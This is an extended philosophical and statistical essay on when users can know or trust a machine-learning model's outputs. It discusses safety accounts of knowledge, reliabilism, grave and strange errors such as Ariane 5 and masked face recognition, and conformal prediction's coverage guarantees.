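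But his treatment of another case supports the opposite conclusion. An enemy tampers with a clock 99 times out of 100, and someone happens to read it when the enemy has left it alone. Vandenburgh thinks this person can know the time, because tampering is rare among clocks in the neighbourhood. By the same reasoning, B could be treated as one bad clock among a hundred. He could answer that the rate of SARS describes a whole population of patients, while the tampering concerns a single object. That difference is real, but the threshold itself doesn't explain why it should matter.

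Still, the proposal sensibly implies that people who deploy models only need a detector that can cope with the shifts they are likely to meet. It also applies to sources other than models. Vandenburgh points out that if generated photographs become common enough on a social media site, seeing a genuine photograph there will no longer be enough to know that the event happened.

### Does the verdict add anything to "47%"?

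At hospital B, the concept of knowledge adds very little. The doctor lacks knowledge because 45% of positive results come from SARS patients, and that figure is already an excellent reason to doubt the result. We could drop the word "knowledge" and report the probability of being right if the two always rose and fell together, but in several kinds of case they don't.

The best-known example is the lottery. Someone holds one of a million tickets and hasn't heard the result of the draw, which has already taken place. The holder's belief that the ticket lost is almost certainly true, yet most people deny that the holder knows it. Safety theorists explain this by saying that the ticket could easily have won, even though a win was improbable, because only a different ball had to be drawn.

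Negative results at B may be like this. They are right 99.4% of the time, with five missed Covid patients for every 799 negatives. If the detector misses Covid patients at random, then on a strict reading of safety no negative result gives knowledge, because any of them could have been wrong. Williamson defends the strict reading by comparing safety from error with safety from being shot. Somebody who is safe from each of a hundred snipers is safe from all of them. But a hundred small risks can add up to a large one, so being safe must mean being at no risk, rather than a small one.

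Setting a threshold for acceptable risk of error allows more knowledge, but it has an odd consequence. With a threshold of 20%, a doctor can know that each of a hundred correct negative Covid results is correct. The chance that all hundred are correct is only about 53%, so the doctor can know each result but not that the whole batch is free of Covid. The strict reading avoids this problem, but it implies that hospitals know almost none of what they seem to know from tests, unless a clear X-ray counts as a different basis for belief from a doubtful one.

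Vandenburgh's own version of the condition, causal safety, is meant to explain why lotteries differ from good tests. Normally Covid causes changes in the lungs, and these cause the positive result. An error is anything that disturbs this connection, such as another illness that produces the same result. Given evidence E, the believer can ignore a possible error e unless

P(e | E) > π or e has actually occurred,

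where π is the threshold. The belief is causally safe if it is true in every situation that fits the evidence once we have set aside the errors that can be ignored. In the lottery, the possibility of a win isn't an error of this kind. The ticket holder has no evidence that the draw itself caused, so nothing allows the holder to set aside a win, however unlikely it is.

The theory also departs from probability because Vandenburgh applies the threshold to each error separately. If 50 people promise to come to a party and each has a 10% chance of staying away, the host's belief that all 50 will come can be causally safe, although the chance of that is about 0.5%. Vandenburgh accepts this result, but a caterer deciding how much food to prepare would do better to use the probability. Treating errors separately also makes the verdict at hospital A depend on how we divide them up. "Healthy patient"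 is a single error with a 16% chance, but if we split it into old scars, poor exposures and so on, each might fall below even a strict threshold.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a program meant to tell gulls from warblers goes by the background, and outputs "gull" when it detects water and "warbler" when it detects land. If 98% of the gulls in its pictures are over water, 98% of the warblers are over land, and the two birds are equally common, the program is right 98% of the time. Vandenburgh still regards its correct outputs as unsafe, because if a warbler took the gull's place over the same water, the program would output "gull" again.

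This verdict doesn't follow from the threshold, because only 2% of "gull" outputs are really warblers, while 16% of positive results at hospital A come from healthy patients. Vandenburgh seems to judge closeness in the SARS case by what is likely at the hospital, but in the warbler case by changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed. Causal safety might supply a common standard, if we say that the water and not the bird caused the output. But a gull is usually over water because it is a gull, so the bird is arguably a cause too. Vandenburgh acknowledges that it is hard to choose the right causal model because animals and their backgrounds are not independent.

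Someone who cares only about probabilities can still object that the program has a 98% probability of being correct only while the birds stay in their usual places, and that it would do much worse at a zoo. But that is a reason to expect errors in other settings. In the original setting, where habitats are stable, Vandenburgh's verdict conflicts with the probability, and a birdwatcher who just wants to record the right species has little reason to care about the verdict.

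### Objections from knowledge that looks unsafe

Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe. In a case from Bogardus's *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012), someone reads the time from an accurate atomic clock. A nearby radioactive isotope could have decayed and disrupted the clock, but it didn't. The reader could easily have been wrong, but seems to know the time. Similarly, if a hospital's technicians almost installed a faulty update last night but cancelled it, this morning's results are as good as yesterday's. Vandenburgh agrees that such beliefs can be knowledge, which is one of his reasons for replacing ordinary safety with causal safety. In *Safety and Future Dependence* (2025), Bin Zhao challenges the safety account without relying on intuitions about such cases. He argues that either some knowledge is unsafe or the account has implausible implications about what a person's knowledge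 depends on.

Sosa himself stopped treating safety as a requirement. On his later view, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and an apt belief counts as a basic kind of knowledge that he calls animal knowledge. An archer's shot can hit the target through skill even if a gust of wind could easily have ruined it. Henry's belief is true because he is good at recognising barns, so he has animal knowledge. He lacks reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp of how good his own belief is.

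By this standard, the doctor at B may also have animal knowledge. The detector is good at telling Covid patients from healthy ones, and that ability produced the correct result. One could object that a hospital full of SARS patients calls for a different competence. Henderson and Horgan make a related point against Sosa, that the reliability needed for knowledge must include sensitivity to risk. The detector lacks this sensitivity, since it gives the same output for SARS and Covid patients.

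Another response is to say that knowledge comes in grades, as Paulson (2024) does in *Epistemic Reasons & Cognitive Self-Monitoring*, partly to settle the dispute about fake barns. Henry could then have knowledge, but not of the best grade. This seems a reasonable description of Henry, but the hospital still has to decide what grade of knowledge a doctor needs before starting treatment.

Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, doubt that people using the ordinary concept of knowledge ever consistently judged that Henry lacks it. Small changes to the story can alter people's judgements, such as placing the façades in the district but too far away for him to have reached any of them. We can make similar changes at hospital B. Suppose its SARS patients all go to a separate building, where another doctor reads their results. Intuitions may waver about whether an error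 is still a close possibility for the doctor in the main building, but we can still calculate how many of that doctor's positive results are right. They come from 95 Covid patients and 16 healthy people, so 86% are right. If half of the SARS patients come back to the main building, the figure falls to 61%.

Williamson's version of the safety condition can't remove the uncertainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warns that anyone who tries to decide whether two cases are similar enough without already making judgements about knowledge will very likely get it wrong. He means the condition to show how knowledge is structured, not to test whether someone has it. This position is coherent, but it won't help a hospital decide whether its doctors know something.

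### What people say about Henry

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to Henry. For *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues surveyed 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York City parks. Each read about Gerald, who drives with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses. To keep attracting tourists, the townspeople have put up façades that look just like houses from the road. Gerald points out a cow and a real house. In one version he has not yet passed any façades, and in the other he has passed many. Participants rated whether Gerald knows he saw a cow, or whether he knows he saw a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

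The researchers excluded people who didn't answer yes when asked whether Gerald thought he saw the object and whether he did see it. That left 169, whose average ratings were:

| What Gerald saw | No façades so far | Many façades so far |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| A real house | 4.11 | 4.51 |

People were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, so the façades may have had some effect. But the averages for the house were still well above the midpoint of 3, and passing many façades made no detectable difference. Participants over 30 gave the house an average of 3.64, while younger ones gave it 4.89. This age difference is probably not real, since *Further insights on fake barn cases and intuition variation* reports that later studies failed to reproduce it.

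The experiment has weaknesses. The analysis omits more than a quarter of the participants, and the cow and house stories differ in more than the risk of a fake. Buckwalter, in *A Guide to Thought Experiments in Epistemology*, later recommended pairs of stories that differ only in the feature under study, which here would mean the same house with and without façades nearby. The ratings for the house also varied more than those for the cow, so there was a good deal of disagreement that the average doesn't show.

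In a later experiment, *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, Turri (2017) used stories in which someone misidentifies several fakes before correctly identifying a real object. A doctor at hospital B is in much the same position after believing several SARS patients' positive results and then a Covid patient's. Participants tended to say that the person knew what the real object was, even after the repeated mistakes, and they seemed to base their judgement on the person's ability.

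These results make it hard to present "Henry doesn't know" as common sense, but they don't show that people would also say the doctor knows. Henry and Gerald see the real object that makes their beliefs true, while the doctor sees a word on a screen, and *Knowledge and Luck* lists this among the main ways such stories differ. If people judge by ability, they may also be less willing to attribute knowledge when a detector can't distinguish the two illnesses. Vandenburgh accepts that the study by Colaço and colleagues gives some support for using the global probability in the barn case, and says that the local reading isn't essential to his theory. But his verdict on hospital B depends on the local reading, because SARS is no longer close when the figures are pooled.

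### Whether a user needs knowledge or a probability

Vandenburgh thinks the verdict matters because it affects whether we may trust a model and act on its outputs. By trusting a model, he means treating its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry. If it is appropriate to stop inquiring about a claim and to act on it only when one knows it, then a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

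Vandenburgh supports this with a legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Few people would hold the company liable, although there is an 80% chance that the bus was one of its own. Many would accept the claim if it came from an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. On his account, the crash caused the eyewitness's report but not the company's market share, so only the report has the connection to the fact that knowledge requires. Experiments suggest that ordinary people make a similar distinction. Turri, in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, found that they deny knowledge based on a statistic about a whole population, such as the share of lottery tickets that lose, but treat information about a particular item differently.

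However, the two kinds of evidence are equally strong only if Blue Buses make up half of the buses in the eyewitness's city. If they make up 20%, out of 100 crashes the eyewitness will correctly report 16 Blue Buses and mistake 16 other buses for Blue Buses, so a report of a Blue Bus is right half the time. Similarly, a positive result at hospital B depends on the individual patient, as the eyewitness's report depends on the individual bus, but lookalikes are so common there that the result is right only about half the time.

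A decision-maker might reply that probabilities and costs are enough. Suppose that isolating a patient costs 1 unit, and leaving a Covid patient on an open ward costs 10. Isolation is worthwhile whenever the probability of Covid is above 10%, so the doctor at B should isolate everyone with a positive result, without knowing which of them have Covid. Now suppose that a drug does 2 units of good to a Covid patient and 3 units of harm to anyone else. The doctor should give it only if

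2p > 3(1 − p), that is, if p > 60%.

At A, where p is 83%, a positive result is enough for the doctor to act on. At B it isn't, and the doctor should first order a test that separates Covid from SARS, if the test is cheap enough. Weighing the effort of checking against what is at stake can also explain why people keep lottery tickets that have almost certainly lost, since checking takes a minute and the prize is large.

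Defenders of the link between knowledge and action can answer that this doctor does act on knowledge, because the doctor knows that 47% of positive results at B are right. That may well be true, but then the doctor needs to know the hospital's error rate, and the decision doesn't depend on whether any particular correct result is too lucky to be knowledge. A hospital can base treatment decisions on probabilities and the consequences of treating or not treating.

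Accuracy is a less satisfying standard when an output serves as grounds for blame. Vandenburgh discusses a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak in which someone steals a phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Suppose men commit nine out of ten phone thefts. Most people think it would be wrong to conclude on that basis that Jake did it, and it would still be wrong if Jake turned out to be the thief. A program that accused people on such grounds might be very accurate, but its correct accusations would be open to the same objection as its false ones. One could count this unfairness among the program's harms, but the 90% figure does not measure it.

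## The view that one grave error is enough to withdraw trust

A program that leads police to arrest an innocent person does serious harm even if it is right about everyone else. In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single error can be so bad that a model no longer counts as reliable, however good its record. If he is right, a grave failure in one setting would be a reason to distrust the model in every setting.

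### A good record and one bad mistake

Process reliabilists judge a model by its proportion of accurate outputs. Humphreys thinks we must also consider how bad its errors are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a forensic program that matches faces to place suspects at a crime scene. Suppose it makes 10,000 correct identifications and then accuses the wrong person. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 99.99%, so a reliabilist would still call it reliable. Humphreys calls such an error statistically insignificant but serious, and thinks it can be enough for us to stop calling the program reliable.

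His own example, retold in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023), is about a person named Roger, who almost always recognises cubes in pictures. When he gets one wrong, he calls it something like a hippopotamus. We would start to wonder whether he had ever known what a cube was.

These errors are serious in different ways. Accusing the wrong person can ruin a life, but the mistake behind it, confusing two similar faces, is an ordinary one that people also make. Roger's mistake harms nobody, but it suggests that he doesn't recognise cubes the way we had assumed, which casts doubt on his correct answers too.

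Humphreys gives no rule for deciding which errors are serious enough, and Durán assumes that the relevant experts can recognise them. But even with a rule, the standard would be very hard to meet. If a model makes a grave error once in 100,000 uses, the chance of at least one such error is about 1% after 1,000 uses and 63% after 100,000. One copy of a program might then be judged unreliable and an identical copy reliable, just because people had used the first copy more. Humphreys could answer that both copies were unreliable all along, but then hardly anything would be reliable. Durán likewise worries that the standard requires more than any theory of justification can provide.

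### Ariane 5

Durán's main historical example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rocket's loss to the inertial reference system, which measures its orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the system's software from Ariane 4, where it worked well, with almost no changes. One step converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

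Durán counts this as a serious error by a system with an excellent record, on Ariane 4 flights and in the tests for Ariane 5. However, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the real units with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the full flight simulations used other software in their place. On Ariane 4, the velocity could not reach the limit while this part of the software was running. The failure was therefore local, and the good record came almost entirely from a setting where it could not happen. It would have been a mistake to treat the explosion as one failure among many successful flights and conclude that the software was still reliable for Ariane 5, or to ground Ariane 4 because of it.

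### Computational reliabilism

Durán defends computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. *Beyond transparency* explains that being reliable means having a propensity to produce true outputs, not merely a good track record. The distinction is useful in the Ariane 5 case, because software with a perfect record on one rocket may have no propensity to work on another.

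Since we can't observe a propensity directly, we need signs of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators. They include technical measures such as accuracy, the sound use of scientific concepts, and the results of trials and expert debate. When a grave error occurs, Durán first asks whether it was random or systematic. A random error might come from a passing hardware fault, and is bad luck rather than a reason to withdraw trust. A systematic error means that something was wrong with the indicators:

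| Problem with the indicator | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate: it holds only under certain conditions | A face matcher meets people in surgical masks | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or developers adapt the program |
| Incorrect: it does not support the belief | Test accuracy serves as proof that a program can recognise criminals by their faces | Adopt a better indicator and give up beliefs that it undermines |
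| Missing: nobody checked something relevant | A program flags a patient for drug misuse because it counts her pets' prescriptions as hers | Have experts and others scrutinise the outputs, and let them overrule earlier assessments |

The program for recognising criminals was about 95% accurate on some 1,850 identity photographs. When its developers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán replies that none of this justifies concluding from someone's face that they are a criminal. So the theory can reject a program with a high score before it makes any notorious mistake.

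### What a rerun can show

Durán proposes telling random errors from systematic ones by running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same grave error, the error is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This works for hardware faults, but many learned models are deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. If a face matcher confuses two men because of an odd shadow in one photograph, it will do so every time. The repetition rules out a passing fault, but it doesn't show whether the problem affects only that photograph or everyone photographed in that light, which someone needs to know to decide how far to withdraw trust. Testing new photographs of the same man, and of other people in similar light, would be much more informative. The part of Durán's condition about "similar" inputs allows for this, but the part about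 identical runs does not.

Models whose outputs are partly random, as chatbots' usually are, create the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30% of its answers to a certain question. If a user gets one such answer and asks again, the second answer will be safe 70% of the time, so the user may dismiss a common error as bad luck.

A reviewer pointed out to Durán that rerunning isn't always possible or sensible, as with Ariane 5, and that it would be wrong to dismiss that failure just because it was random. Durán answers that such cases involve an incorrect indicator, and so fall under a different condition, the anti-defeat clause. Under this clause, people can keep relying on an indicator unless they have available a better one that would make them give up their belief in the output. For Ariane 5, the better indicator would have to account for whether the system could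 handle the 64-bit numbers it received.

Durán may concede too much here. Nobody could fly the same rocket again, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board describes simulations that reproduced the failure using the software and the actual flight data. The flight itself also effectively included a rerun, since the two units ran identical software and failed for the same reason. The designers had included a backup to protect against random hardware failures, but a second copy of the same software could not protect against a design error.

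The anti-defeat clause is hard to apply because it is unclear when an indicator counts as "available". Before Ariane 5's launch, the project partners had the planned trajectory but agreed to leave it out of the system's requirements. If an indicator is available only once somebody has worked it out, the engineers were entitled to trust the software until it failed. They weren't entitled to if "available" includes indicators they could have obtained with reasonable effort, because a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The second reading is more useful, since under the first, people could remain entitled to trust a system by not testing it. Ariane 5 also seems to fit the "inadequate" row of the table better than the "incorrect" one, because the software's record on Ariane 4 was a good indicator for Ariane 4.

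### Suspending trust when people wear masks

Durán responds to inadequate indicators with conditional reliability. If a face matcher is reliable for uncovered faces and people start wearing masks, we should suspend our trust in it while they wear them, but we need not discard it. We can trust it again when the masks come off, or when developers produce a version that handles them.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, measured how masks affect face recognition for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They added digital masks to photographs of travellers and tested 89 pre-pandemic programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The most accurate programs failed to match about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the largest masks. Other programs' failure rates rose from under 1% to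 between 20% and 50%. They noted that a second attempt might not help a traveller if the failure was systematic.

False matches, where a program mistakes one person for another, generally became slightly rarer. This complicates Durán's example, in which masks lead to grave misidentifications. For the best programs, a match was about as good a sign of identity as before, but a failure to match was much less informative, so a border officer had reason to suspend trust in failures to match but not in matches.

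Later that year, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, tested 65 newer programs. Some developers had reduced their failures on masked faces by up to a factor of ten, so some trust could resume. But when both photographs showed masks, most programs made 10 to 100 times as many false matches. "Masked faces" were therefore two settings with different risks, and an officer who relied on the earlier result would have been wrong about one of them.

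Conditional reliability is therefore useful only to someone who knows which conditions matter. Someone who learns about them only through a grave error can apply that knowledge only to later cases. A doctor at hospital B who discovers the SARS problem after treating the wrong patient can stop trusting positive results there, while colleagues at hospital A continue to trust theirs. A reliabilist can say that the doctor's belief before the discovery was unjustified, but the doctor had no way to act on that at the time.

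The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board argues that the specification of every mission-critical device should state the device's operating limits. This could make the condition useful earlier. If the reference system's specification had stated its limits, someone could have compared them with Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch. This works for limits that the designers know about or could work out from the code, but a learned model may have limits that nobody has thought of.

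### Errors that people find strange

Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one with two features. It results from a change to the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and people who knew the right answer would find the output radically wrong. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Unaltered photographs can cause strange errors too.

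Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody can anticipate what these errors will be. People expect a wrong answer to be close to the right one, such as "hippopotamus" for an elephant, but a model may group the possible answers differently. People also can't tell which inputs will trigger the error. They conclude that the number of errors doesn't fully determine how justified we are in believing an output.

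They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. A reliabilist has to say that the AI's answer is better justified, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny follows from the numbers alone. If the two make their errors independently, though, the AI is right in 84% of their disagreements:

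(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

The example also fits their argument poorly, because they doubt that a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong. Their better example is a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases and diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis. Doctors may have learned to check for their colleagues' usual mistakes, but they have no such habits for a model's strange ones.

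Humphreys suggested ruling out strange errors by counting a model as reliable only if no input could push its output more than a distance δ from the truth, on a measure that experts agree on. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no finite test can establish that a model meets this limit. Even if 10,000 random cases produce no strange error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The limit could also force a hospital to replace an accurate model that occasionally makes strange errors with one that makes more errors of a familiar kind.

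Vandenburgh replies that strange errors aren't special to machine learning. Mistaking a façade for a barn is also strange, given what the two are made of. On this view, the probability of meeting such an error matters, not its strangeness. This seems right for trust in an output, and testers can count strange errors without having predicted them. But the count applies only to the mix of cases they tested, and because the triggers are hard to see, testers can't easily tell whether a new setting contains more of them. The strangeness of a model's errors is therefore a good reason to test it again before using it in a new setting, but it doesn't make an output in a well-tested setting less likely to be correct.

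### Less reliable, or not reliable enough

The probability of an error does not measure how much harm it does. Arguments from severity can confuse the claim that a model is less reliable than we thought with the claim that we need it to be more reliable because its errors do more harm. For example, someone might use the same face matcher to sort holiday photographs and to choose whom to arrest. If the mix of faces is the same, the matcher is equally reliable in both uses, but it needs to be far more reliable when it is used to choose whom to arrest.

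Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the threshold for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. In their comparison, remembering that the bank is open on Saturdays may be good enough if a late deposit means a small fine, but not if it means disaster. On this view, Humphreys could be right that the forensic program is unreliable, meaning that it falls below the threshold for accusing people. But that would have been true before its first mistake, since a wrongful accusation was always going to be terrible.

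An expected-cost calculation, like the earlier one about the drug for Covid patients, keeps the claims apart. Let p now be the probability that a match is wrong, G the gain from acting on a correct match and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. If doing nothing costs nothing, acting is worthwhile when

p < G / (G + L).

Suppose that 2% of matches are wrong, and that a check costs 1 unit per match, catches 95% of wrong matches and never rejects a correct one.

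| Use of the match | G | L | Result per 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort photographs | 1 | 1 | 98 − 2 = +96 |
| Arrest on the match alone | 10 | 1,000 | 980 − 2,000 = −1,020 |
| Check first, then arrest | 10 | 1,000 | 980 − 100 − 100 = +780 |

The program is equally reliable in all three rows. For sorting photographs, p can be as high as 50%, but for arrests it has to be below about 1%. The police can meet that standard without abandoning the program by checking its matches.

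A US court recently took a similar approach. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a Kentucky man sued a detective after police jailed him for check fraud because of a face match, though he had not been at the bank. The judge let the case go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The rule as reported doesn't depend on how often the program is wrong. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is a strong reason to require corroboration, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. Some would say accuracy could never be enough here. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, suggest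 that some high-stakes decisions also need a moral justification, which reliability doesn't supply.

Still, one grave error should end our trust in some cases, even outside Humphreys's special category. A simple rule that goes back to Laplace estimates an error rate as (errors + 1) / (cases + 2). After 10,000 correct matches, the forensic program's estimated error rate is about 1 in 10,000, and a mistake on the next match raises it to about 1 in 5,000. The program's estimated accuracy barely changes, but the expected harm doubles. If G is 10 and L is 70,000, the highest acceptable error rate is about 1 in 7,000, so acting on the program's matches was reasonable before the mistake but not after it. Laplace's rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, an assumption that failed on Ariane 5.

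## Which cases should count when judging a single output

Laplace's rule doesn't determine which earlier cases to count, so to judge how far to trust one patient's positive result, a doctor at hospital B has to choose a reference group of past cases. The patient belongs to many groups, such as people with a positive result, patients at hospital B, and children, and the detector's error rate may differ in each. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it goes back at least to John Venn in 1866.

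Hans Reichenbach's well-known advice was to use the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. The two halves of this advice conflict, because narrow groups contain few cases. Suppose each of the hundred hospitals has followed up 1,000 patients:

| Positive results counted | Number of past results | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All hundred hospitals | about 11,500 | ±0.7 percentage points |
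| Hospital B | 201 | ±7 points |
| Hospital B, same sex and ten-year age band | about 10 | about ±30 points |
| This patient only | 0 | no estimate |

The 83% figure for all hospitals is precise, but it mostly describes patients at hospitals where SARS is rare. The global view of reliability favours wide groups like the hundred hospitals, and the local view favours narrower ones. But as with Beebe's types of process, always choosing the narrower group eventually leads to one that contains only the patient and has no past record.

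Reichenbach's advice also doesn't settle which group to use when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the patient at B is a child, and nobody has followed up any children at B. The doctor knows that positive results are right 47% of the time at B and 95% of the time for children across the hundred hospitals. But children at B may be a small part of both groups, so the share of their positive results that are right could be almost anything.

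### Conformal prediction

Statisticians have asked what a method can guarantee about its errors, and for whom, instead of choosing a group and counting its errors. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, lets a model give several answers when it is unsure and guarantees how often the right answer will be among them.

Suppose a new version of the detector gives each patient three probabilities, for Covid, SARS and neither, and a hospital wants sets of answers that contain the truth for 90% of patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version of the method. Applied to the detector, it has four steps:

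1. Take past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use for training, say 99 of them.
2. Give each patient a score for how badly the detector did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n past patients and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
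4. For a new patient, work out the score that each answer would have if it were correct, and output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the output contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for Covid, 0.35 for SARS and 0.10 for neither gets the set {Covid, SARS}. A patient with 0.97 for neither gets {neither}.

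The method works because the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 past ones. The new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This argument requires no assumptions about X-rays, diseases or the quality of the detector. A bad detector still reaches 90%, but its sets are larger and less useful.

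The 90% is an average over both new patients and the possible samples of past patients used to set the threshold. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee behind a test score holds only before anyone draws the sample, since an unlucky sample can mislead. The same is true of the 90%. With 99 past patients, one hospital's threshold will typically cover between about 83% and 95% of its new patients.

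The 90% is also an average over patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of the people in nine tenths of the population and for 45% of the rest, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges are right 95% of the time, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If 4% of the patients are that young, 99% coverage for the others keeps the average at 95%. The problem is worse for the hundred hospitals, because 90.9% coverage at the other 99 would keep the average at about 90% even if coverage at hospital B were zero.

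### Why no method can promise 90% for every patient

Patients would presumably prefer a guarantee that applies to them. The set would then have to contain the truth with 90% probability for each possible input, in this case each possible X-ray. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

A useless method can guarantee a 90% chance of including the right answer for every individual X-ray. It ignores the X-ray and outputs all three possible answers 90% of the time and an empty set 10% of the time. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), any method with this guarantee must include every possible answer, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 90%, provided that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. In *Conformal Prediction Through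 the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) conclude that with three possible answers, the sets must contain at least 2.7 answers on average. When the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the average length of the range must be infinite.

The proof uses one X-ray, from a patient with Covid, and a hypothetical second world that is exactly like ours except that anyone with precisely this X-ray has SARS. X-rays almost never repeat exactly, so the past data will almost certainly contain no copy of this one and will look the same in both worlds. A method that learns from those data must therefore treat the X-ray the same way in both. In the second world it has to include SARS 90% of the time to meet its guarantee, so it also has to do so in ours. The same argument applies to "neither", and to every other X-ray. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short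 proof along these lines, in which the answer for the chosen input becomes a random draw from all the possible answers.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the result from inputs that never repeat to inputs that are rare compared with the number of past cases. If the only input were a patient's sex, by contrast, each value would occur often and the hospital could simply count.

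Dismissing the second world as absurd requires an assumption about the data, namely that X-rays that differ by one pixel do not show different diseases. With suitable assumptions, the impossibility disappears. If the answer depends linearly on the inputs, with normally distributed errors of constant variance, the standard prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input. Under the weaker assumption that nearby inputs have similar distributions of answers, some methods have coverage that approaches the target at each input as data accumulate.

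Buijsman's similarity range relies on a comparable idea, that a program's record on similar inputs is a guide to its reliability on this one. This requires both the diseases and the program's errors to vary smoothly from case to case. The errors sometimes may not, as suggested by a classifier that called a panda a gibbon after an invisible change to the image.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that the doctor's ranges be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. An easy way to meet it is to make the ranges right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the misses fell in a single group of that size, the ranges would be wrong for only 5% of its patients. They proved that, without assumptions, essentially no method can do better than this, and they consider the resulting ranges far too wide. When prediction errors follow a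 bell curve, the ranges are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges, which some doctors might accept, but the difference is larger when extreme values are more common.

The demand is still hard to meet because it covers every sufficiently large group, however strange. If no two patients have the same record, a rule can pick out almost any list of patients, including a list of those whose ranges were wrong. The definition of local unreliability avoids this problem by requiring the settings to be identifiable.

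### Groups named in advance

Much more is possible once someone lists the groups that matter. If the groups don't overlap, the hospitals can run conformal prediction separately in each, with one threshold for hospital B and another for the rest. Each group then needs enough past cases of its own, at least nine for 90% coverage. With only eight, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to include every answer.

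Overlapping groups are harder, because a child at B would have one threshold as a child and another as a patient at B. Barber and colleagues use the more cautious threshold, which is safe but can make the sets very large. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead calculate each patient's threshold by adding an amount for every group the patient belongs to. They choose these amounts with quantile regression, a method that fits a line or surface with a given share of the data below it, so that about 90% of the scores in each group fall below the thresholds. They also include the new patient in the fit, trying different values for the unknown score, so that the procedure treats this patient exactly like the past ones.

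With n past cases and m groups, the coverage in a group that makes up a share p of the population is at least 90%, and for continuous scores it is at most

90% + m / ((n + 1)p).

With 999 past cases and ten groups, a group that makes up 20% of the population gets at most 5 percentage points more coverage than it needs. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit is 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. The error is on the safe side, but it gives the doctor larger sets of answers, and when there are more independent groups than past cases, the sets contain every answer. Gibbs and colleagues can remove the excess by letting a random draw decide borderline answers.

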